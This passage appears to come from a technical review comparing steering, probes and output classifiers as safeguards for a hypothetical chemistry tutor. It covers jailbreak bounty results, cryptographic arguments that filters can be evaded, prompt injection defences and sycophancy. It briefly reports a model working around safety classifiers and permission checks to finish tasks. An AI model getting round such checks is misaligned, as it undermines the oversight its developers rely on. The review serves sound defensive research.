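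Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of this system as a baseline. They found that its output classifier could pass text that looked harmless by itself but was harmful as an answer to the prompt. They therefore replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. It was larger than the old output classifier, so filtering took about 50% more compute.

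A cascade of two exchange classifiers reduced the compute required. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one about three times its size. A false alarm at the first stage uses extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the small classifier can have a low threshold. It escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about $1/3+0.1\times1\approx0.43$ units. Most of the overall saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which reduced compute threefold by itself.

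The January 2026 system uses a linear probe as the first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month of tests, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. The following table shows how much compute each of the four systems uses for filtering, relative to the baseline, and how many high-risk vulnerabilities each had per thousand attack queries. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if one strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

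| System | Guarded model | Relative cost of filtering | Vulnerability rate | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

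The guarded models differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the filters. Cunningham and colleagues think the model makes little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight target questions, offered larger rewards for universal jailbreaks, and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made attackers more efficient, which would make the later filters look worse than they are.

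The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally vulnerable and discoveries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The last system's single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is also weak evidence by itself. The three later systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. On the same assumptions, a count this low would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so reading the prompt and response together probably helps.

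The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' version of that system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The last system also refused slightly more often than the two before it.

More recent tests suggest that the human attackers missed a good deal. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared how an automated attack system and its bounty programmes performed against three generations of classifiers for biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The update does not give the classifiers' failure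 rates, but it shows that a filter can look more robust than it is when people find few ways past it.

### Probes as filters

Unlike a steering vector, a probe doesn't change the activations it reads, so the model produces the same text as it would without the probe unless the system blocks the exchange. A probe also uses far less computation than a separate language model.

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks, close to the rate for a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. The researchers don't say why, but the structure of the residual stream suggests an explanation.

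Let $u_0$ be the embedding and $u_k$ what layer $k$ adds, so that the stream after layer $l$ is $h^l=u_0+\dots+u_l$. Leaving out the constant term, a probe on that layer alone computes

$$w\cdot h^l=\sum_{k=0}^{l}w\cdot u_k$$

It reads every contribution up to layer $l$ along the same direction $w$ and misses all later ones. A probe on all $L$ layers instead computes

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}w_l\cdot h^l=\sum_{k=0}^{L}c_k\cdot u_k,\qquad c_k=\sum_{l=\max(k,1)}^{L}w_l$$

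From layer 1 onwards, a multi-layer probe can give each layer's contribution its own direction $c_k$. For the tutor, it could combine signs of a restricted request in the middle layers with signs of a recipe in later ones, even if the recipe's contribution has partly cancelled the earlier signal. It can also reproduce any single-layer probe by setting the other weights to zero. The extra weights could cause overfitting, but Cunningham and colleagues had enough data to avoid this, since a quarter of their training set was sufficient.

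The probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. They ranked attacks less similarly than two external classifiers did, and averaging the probe's score with that of the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which slightly favours the combination. But equal weights did nearly as well, so tuning the weights probably explains little of the gain.

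The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a drawback for a chemistry tutor. If the probe is only a first stage, these requests can go on to a second check, but if the developer used it alone, the tutor would refuse them.

### Whether an output check adds to an input check

Input filters are simpler because they make one decision before the model starts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests how much an output check adds. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement, in this case whether a text is harmful. The guarded model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is very small by current standards.

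They used 970 prompts from two public test sets, 720 labeled harmful and 250 harmless ones that often contain alarming words. The input-only system blocks a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold. The tiered system blocks prompts with high scores, lets those with low scores through, and has Jev check the answer when the score is in between. The table gives their original settings and the best settings they found at a 4% refusal rate on harmless prompts.

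| System | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers checked, share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Input only, original threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Input only, retuned | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Tiered, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

With the original settings, the tiered system refuses fewer harmless prompts but answers more harmful ones. At equal refusal rates, its advantage is 0.7 percentage points, or about five prompts. The researchers chose these thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. They then tuned both systems on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Each system answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones. The best tiered setting no longer used any output checks.

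The output check also made many mistakes. In the original tiered system, it blocked 13 of 79 answers, and a manual review found that six of these were harmless. But it did allow answers to some questions that had looked risky as prompts. For example, Jev gave "What is suicide?" a moderately high score as a prompt, but the answer scored 0.03 and reached the user.

The experiment put output checking at a disadvantage. Jev received the answer without the prompt, the weakness that led Cunningham and colleagues to adopt exchange classifiers. The main measure also counts every answer to a prompt labeled harmful as a failure, even if the answer is safe. An output filter therefore loses points when it correctly passes a safe answer to such a prompt, while an input filter gains points by blocking the prompt. In a sample of 40 answers the unfiltered model gave to these prompts, six were safe.

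The prompts also stated their purpose openly. In the causal chain described earlier, an output filter is most useful when a disguised request goes unrecognized, and these test sets contain few such cases. The result is good evidence that a carefully tuned input filter can handle openly worded requests, but little evidence about disguised ones or about a filter that reads the prompt and answer together.

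### Filters in deployed systems

Because a filter is separate from the model's weights, a developer can give different users different filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and has filters for risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users of Mythos have looser ones. A school could similarly give its chemistry teachers a less restrictive tutor without training a second model.

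Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses. The breadth of the filters also varies with the model's abilities. In its summaries of later system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same filters for chemical and biological weapons as Claude Opus 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm.

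A wide margin can affect ordinary questions. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, "What is protein?" triggered its filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The system then switched the user to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This replacement makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that these filters fired on roughly 5% of ordinary queries. That is a hundred times the 0.05% measured for Sonnet 4.5, though the 5% is a rough estimate and Fable's filters cover more subjects.

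The two-stage design is still in use. The security company NeuralTrust reports that in Opus 5's cybersecurity filter, a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a language model. Some checks run after the response instead. Anthropic lists among its safeguards real-time classifiers that block text and more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks. An offline classifier can't stop the answer it examines, but it can help the company find an attacker or repair the real-time filter.

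Besides the final answer, monitoring can also cover a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's monitors look for unsafe behaviour in both, as one of several layers of protection. How well this works depends on what the model writes down, since an intention to cheat is easier to detect if the model states it in its reasoning.

These filters can protect only the traffic that passes through them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A model that can take actions may also find a way around a filter. During internal use, Anthropic observed Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, apparently to finish the user's task.

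### Theoretical limits

Better classifiers can't remove every weakness of filtering. Glukhov and colleagues relate the problem of filtering programs to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but the long struggle to detect malicious software suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

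Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is that the same ordinary text can be harmless to one reader and carry forbidden information to another, depending on what each knows. They assume that the model can re-express any text in any reversible way, and that the filter must forbid every version the user can convert back into something forbidden. If the filter has no information about what the user knows, any output might be such a version, so it has to permit everything or nothing.

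The proof covers filters that read only the output. An exchange classifier, which also reads the prompt, can do better when the prompt reveals how to interpret the answer. Disguising a request can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that disguised both request and answer, and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks is concerning because a better disguise might reduce accuracy even less.

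A user can also combine harmless answers from separate conversations into something harmful, and a filter that evaluates one exchange at a time cannot detect this. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating filtering as a security problem and adding measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, as its main result, that for some possible models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for quickly creating a message that nobody can read without a set amount of computation. A harmful prompt can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

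A related theorem shows that for any model, there can be another whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can tell from the original model's outputs. This holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, provided the filter can't break the cryptography. But this theorem also constructs its own standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter has access to. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is easy where harm is easy to recognise, and are more concerned with cases such as a complex business plan whose harmful consequences are hard to foresee. A synthesis recipe in plain language is much easier to recognise, so this result has less bearing on the tutor.

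Both theorems establish that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for prompt filters may behave in a contrived way. Their prompt-filter result also assumes that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals during use. This assumption excludes probes, which read activations after the model has done the computationally intensive work. The theorem does not establish whether a linear probe could then detect the harmful content.

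## Cost and prevention compared

A linear probe and a separate language model can both filter the chemistry tutor's output, but the language model may need 30,000 times as much computation. Steering methods vary even more in how much computation they need, so the developer has to estimate it for a particular method rather than for steering or filtering in general.

### Operations per token

Suppose the tutor has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. As before, it needs two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion. Multiplying a vector of $d$ numbers by a matrix with $m$ rows takes about $2md$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per matrix entry. This gives the following counts.

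| Intervention | Operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Clamping one SAE feature | $4\times4{,}096\approx16{,}000$ | 0.0001% |
| Probe on every layer | $2\times32\times4{,}096\approx262{,}000$ | 0.002% |
| AlphaSteer at one layer | $2\times4{,}096^2\approx34$ million | 0.2% |
| Encoding with an SAE of 65,536 features | $2\times4{,}096\times65{,}536\approx537$ million | 3.4% |
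| Classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 50% |

Clamping one feature takes little compute if the SAE applies a separate threshold to each feature, as Gemma Scope does, because the developer needs only one row of the encoder. An SAE that keeps only the most active features has to compute every feature first. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction also requires the whole encoder, and decoding can take as much compute again.

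Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, but this is too low. They assume 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The architecture printed by Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives

$$2\times62\times5{,}376=666{,}624$$

The correction doesn't affect their argument, since a 4-billion-parameter classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many operations.

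In a cascade like that of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so the classifier uses about 0.44 billion operations per token, averaged over all traffic. Running the full SAE encoder on every token takes more. A filter can therefore use less compute than SAE-targeted steering, depending on how each is built.

Memory use follows a similar order. At 16 bits per number, a steering vector takes 8 kilobytes and the probe about 260 kilobytes. The SAE's encoder and decoder together need about 1.1 gigabytes, and the classifier needs 8 gigabytes.

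Measured speed can fall further than expected from these counts. Yeon and colleagues measured 208.3 tokens per second for an unsteered Llama-3 8B on an A100 graphics processor. SAE steering reduced this to 181.8, and their graph-regularised version reduced it to 170.9, 18% below the unsteered speed. Their system skips the intervention when the estimated risk is low, so the slowdown depends on how many tokens it steers.

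### Set-up and access

Once a developer has recorded the activations, computing a steering vector takes very little work. For $N$ examples, $L$ layers and width $D$, the work grows in proportion to $LND$ for a difference of means and, according to Sheng and colleagues, $L(ND^2+D^3)$ for AlphaSteer. With 1,000 examples and one layer of the tutor, a difference of means takes about 4 million operations and AlphaSteer about 85 billion. Running the tutor on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each takes about 1.6 quadrillion, so recording the activations accounts for nearly all the work in both cases.

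Sheng and colleagues rank CAST as needing the most compute of the steering methods they compare, because it has to search for a threshold. They consider all of these methods far less demanding than training the model's weights. Training an SAE takes much more compute than these steering methods, as the earlier estimate for Gemma Scope shows, but it is unnecessary if someone has already published one for the model and layer.

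Filters need labelled exchanges, which can cost more to produce than the training itself. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the probe needs when it runs. The original labels from their synthetic data worked about as well, so a developer could do without the large classifier.

Steering vectors, SAEs and probes are each built for a specific model. If the developer replaces the tutor's model, they will need to rebuild all three. They can keep a classifier that reads text, but should recalibrate it.

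All three also require access to activations. A developer who rents a model through a service that returns only text can still check its output, but can't attach a probe and can steer the model only if the provider offers steering.

### Latency and blocked answers

Adding a fixed vector causes no noticeable delay, but a filter that checks the finished answer makes the user wait for both generation and the check before seeing anything. At 208 tokens per second, generating a 400-token answer takes about 1.9 seconds.

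As a compromise, a streaming system can hold back the latest $b$ tokens while the filter scores them. If the model writes $s$ tokens per second, this delays the text by $b/s$ seconds. In the earlier example with a 16-token average, the score became positive at the tenth harmful token. Holding back ten tokens would have kept all the harmful text from the user and delayed the answer by only 0.05 seconds. This works if the harm shows up quickly in the score, but a procedure that looks harmless for several paragraphs would need a much longer buffer.

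Blocking an answer also wastes the computation used to generate it. If the filter blocks 1% of answers after 400 tokens, the tutor wastes an average of four tokens per request. The waste is small in ordinary use but grows when many users try to get around the safeguards. *BarrierSteer* (2026) points out that text-level checks add the most overhead when the system has to detect an unsafe answer and then generate a safer one.

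If a detector flags the prompt, the system can skip generation and return a fixed refusal, which takes no computation beyond the check. A steered model has to generate its refusal, which takes about a trillion operations for 64 tokens.

### Steering and refusing with the same detector

Most comparisons of steering and filtering change the detector along with the intervention, so a difference in results may come from the detector. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) uses the same detector for both, a linear probe that reads the model's activations on the prompt once. When the probe flags a prompt, one version adds a refusal vector throughout the answer, and the other returns a fixed refusal message.

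The version with the fixed message is an input filter, because it never examines an answer. The comparison therefore shows what steering adds once a detector has flagged a request, but it does not test how well a filter recognises harmful text.

The steering experiment used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. These models have no attention and carry information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, but each layer still adds its output to a residual stream. The refusal vector was the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, and it was added at eight layers. The last two columns of the table show refusals on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The OR-Bench prompts are the harder of the two sets.

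| System | Attack success | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Steering towards refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

The small difference on OR-Bench comes from the 21% of prompts that the detector wrongly flagged. With the fixed message, all of them got a refusal, while the steered model refused 94% of them, so the gap on the whole benchmark is about $0.06\times21\approx1.3$ percentage points. All these percentages would fit a sample of 80 prompts, in which case the gap is a single prompt.

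Bosco and Srinivasan counted refusals by their wording, so an answer that refused and then complied could count as a refusal. When they rescored 50 steered answers with Llama Guard, a publicly available safety classifier, attack success was still 0%. They conclude that steering adds no defensive strength of its own here.

The detector prevented over-refusal. In a separate test, steering every prompt stopped as many attacks as steering only the prompts the detector flagged, but it made the model refuse 86.0% of harmless prompts. With the detector, the model refused 12.0%, the same as without any defence.

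Steering matched the fixed refusal in the main tests, which ended after 64 tokens, but not on longer answers. When answers could run to 256 tokens, 17.5% of attacks from one family of jailbreaks succeeded at the same steering strength, and only 10.5% of the answers were coherent. Weaker steering kept the text coherent but stopped almost no attacks, while stronger steering made it incoherent. Some answers began with a refusal and then drifted back to the request, much like the recoveries from steering described earlier. A fixed refusal avoids this because the model writes nothing.

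Steering also did worse on some kinds of jailbreak. Even at 64 tokens, 30.0% of attacks from a second family and 16.5% from a third succeeded. The fixed refusal would have stopped every one of these prompts that the detector flagged. For requests that a detector can recognise from the prompt, the experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the fixed refusal than the equal scores in the table suggest.

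### Where to compute the vector and where to add it

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether it matters where a direction is computed (the estimation site) and where it is added (the application site). They used two sites, the block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, and the residual stream itself. In the transformer Mistral-7B, the block's output is the attention output. The residual stream vector was much longer than the block's output (27.9 times as long in Mistral), so they kept the absolute length of the added vector the same in all three conditions.

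| Estimation site | Application site | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block output | Block output | 6% | 15% |
| Block output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Changing where the vector was estimated made a large difference in both models. In Falcon-Mamba, the vector from the residual stream mostly produced repetitive text, which the judging model counted as a successful attack. The 100% success rate therefore does not mean that users received usable instructions.

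The application site made no difference in Falcon-Mamba, as one would expect from its structure. If $h$ is the residual stream, $y$ the block's output and $u$ the direction, then

$$h+(y+\alpha u)=(h+y)+\alpha u$$

In Mistral, the difference of eight percentage points could be due to chance, since each condition had only 100 prompts. But the data also fit a true difference of almost 20 points, and the two sites did differ at other strengths, though neither was consistently higher. The claim that it doesn't matter where the intervention is applied is therefore well supported for Falcon-Mamba but only tentative for transformers.

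The experiment compared two sites within the same layers, so it does not show that depth is irrelevant. It does not rule out computing vectors in the residual stream either, as most of the steering methods described earlier do. Such a vector could also prevent attacks in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, but only over a narrow range of low strengths.

More positively, they also found that refusal directions carry over between models. They mapped a direction from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba using 64 labelled prompts, then used it to detect a kind of harm missing from those labels. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the mapped direction detected 74.2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed in Falcon-Mamba from the same 64 prompts. A developer who changes models might therefore be able to reuse some of the earlier work.

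### Comparisons involving SAE features

Yeon and colleagues report that their SAE system distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than Llama Guard on three benchmarks, even when Llama Guard checked both the prompt and the answer. The SAE system also lowered general capability by an average of 4.2 points. Because the two systems use different detectors, the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from steering.

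SAE features may also generalise better than an ordinary steering vector. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) introduces CC-Delta, which steers with selected SAE features, and compares it with steering by a difference-of-means vector. On types of jailbreak absent from the training data, CC-Delta did better in every model tested. The gap was especially large in Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference-of-means vector severely damaged the model's usefulness.

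None of these experiments tests activation steering, SAE-targeted steering and an output filter with the same detector. Any ranking of the three has to combine results from different models, prompts and definitions of success.

### When a fixed refusal is not enough

A fixed refusal prevents harm but gives the user little help. A student who asks how to make a restricted chemical might benefit from an explanation of the danger and a safe experiment that demonstrates the same principle. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards such answers.

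The researchers use two vectors. The refusal vector comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Since both groups are harmful, the vector is less likely to mix refusing with recognising harm. The alternative vector comes from comparing refusals that explain the problem and suggest something safe with refusals that do neither. The researchers then remove any component along the refusal vector from the alternative vector.

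The system steers only if the prompt's activations have a positive average cosine similarity to the refusal vectors across all layers. The strengths of the two vectors then change as the answer proceeds. At token $i$ of a maximum $T=512$,

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)=\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}(0)\Big(1-\sqrt{i/T}\Big),\qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{alt}}(i)=\lambda_{\mathrm{alt}}(0)\Big(1+\sqrt{i/T}\Big)$$

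In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by token 128, while the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so the model begins by refusing and then turns to the alternative.

On four sets of harmful prompts, steering raised the share of answers with a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1% in this model. The steered share was 51.9% when scored with a second judging model, still well above the shares for the other steering methods. Accuracy on arithmetic questions barely changed, at 74.3% with steering and 74.6% without.

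But some of the added alternatives contained harmful information. Among answers that offered an alternative, the share containing harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because alternatives also became three times as common, such answers rose from about 2% to 13% of all answers. For a tutor dealing with restricted chemicals, the additional alternatives don't justify this increase. In Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered alternatives in most refusals, steering lowered the share of safe alternatives from 84.3% to 83.1%.

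A filter could also produce a constructive answer by having the model rewrite a refusal. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may give better answers if a second generation is practical for the developer. Steering's advantage is that it needs only one generation.

Steering also has an advantage when the system needs information from a text that a filter would discard. *CounterSteer* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the model reads for a user. On GLM-4.5-Air, a filter called PIGuard prevented all 180 attempted compromises but reduced the model's usefulness on harmless tasks by 42%. CounterSteer caused no such loss, and under attack the model was over four times as useful as with the filter. On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer reduced compromises by 81%.

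These filters check incoming text, so the result doesn't apply directly to output filters. CounterSteer also made answers worse in ways its main measure didn't capture. On one set of web-page summaries without an attack, a judging model rated the steered answers 38.5% as useful as normal ones, and manual reading confirmed that they had lost facts.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has no obvious trigger. A student might state a false chemical formula in an ordinary question, and a filter would need access to the right formula to detect the tutor's mistaken agreement. Resampling also takes a lot of compute when faults are common. If 40% of answers were sycophantic and a perfect filter rejected them, the tutor would need an average of $1/0.6\approx1.67$ drafts per answer.

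Steering could shift the model away from agreement in every conversation with a few thousand additions per token. It is less clear whether steering would make the tutor more accurate. In the earlier experiment by Bajwa and Poesio, steering on mathematics questions moved the model's judgement of sycophancy and its own sycophantic replies in opposite directions. The main reason to steer here is that sycophancy is hard to filter, and the developer would have to test the steered model's free-form answers.

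### What each intervention cannot stop

A filter can't stop harmful text it doesn't flag, and conditional steering has the same weakness. In Llama-3.1, Kwon and colleagues' check missed 23.5% of harmful prompts. If a system uses one detector for both steering and filtering, any request the detector misses gets past both.

Steering every prompt removes the dependence on a detector. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this on Mistral with attacks adapted to their defence. These attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time when steering depended on the detector and 2.3% when the system steered every prompt. But steering every prompt made the model refuse 69.0% of harmless prompts, which would make it useless as a tutor.

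A filter can't undo an action or take back text that the user has already read. Suppose an AI tutor can order supplies for a school laboratory. A filter that checks only the final answer runs after the order has gone out. To prevent the order, the developer has to check the model's request to use the tool before the tool runs. Steering can change the model's decision before it makes the request, but it isn't guaranteed to work in any given case.

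Some inputs make steering fail or backfire. In Mistral, steering towards refusal raised the success rate of one family of jailbreaks from 63.5% to 78.0%. For another family, a steering strength of 2 lowered the rate from 97% to 15%, but a strength of 3 lowered it only to 78%, partly because the text started to become incoherent. A developer who calibrates the strength on one kind of prompt could therefore make the model less safe on another.

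Steering also needs an existing behaviour to strengthen. Codestral-Mamba is a code model with little safety training, and Bosco and Srinivasan found no steering strength at which it refused coherently. Yet a detector on the same activations flagged every jailbreak they tried, so a system that returned a fixed message whenever the detector flagged one would have stopped them all.

The table compares the three interventions for the 8-billion-parameter tutor.

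| Intervention | Cost | Preventive power | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | About 4,096 additions per token and layer. Requires access to activations. | Can prevent a harmful answer before its first word, but depends on the model, the strength and the length of the answer. Can backfire. | Changes everything the model writes while steering is on. Causes heavy over-refusal if applied to every prompt at a strength that stops attacks. |
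| SAE-targeted steering | About 16,000 operations per token to clamp one feature, or 537 million to run the whole encoder. Requires an SAE for the chosen layer. | Beat a difference of means on unfamiliar jailbreaks in one comparison. Cannot control information that the SAE fails to capture. | Clamping to zero changes nothing where the feature is inactive, if the system restores the reconstruction error. Adding a feature direction affects every prompt. |
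| Output filter | About 262,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a 4-billion-parameter classifier. Wastes the text it blocks. A text classifier needs no access to activations. | Can stop any harmful text it recognises, whatever made the model write it. Misses unflagged text, text already shown and actions it doesn't check. | Leaves accepted answers unchanged if it only blocks. False alarms withhold harmless answers. |
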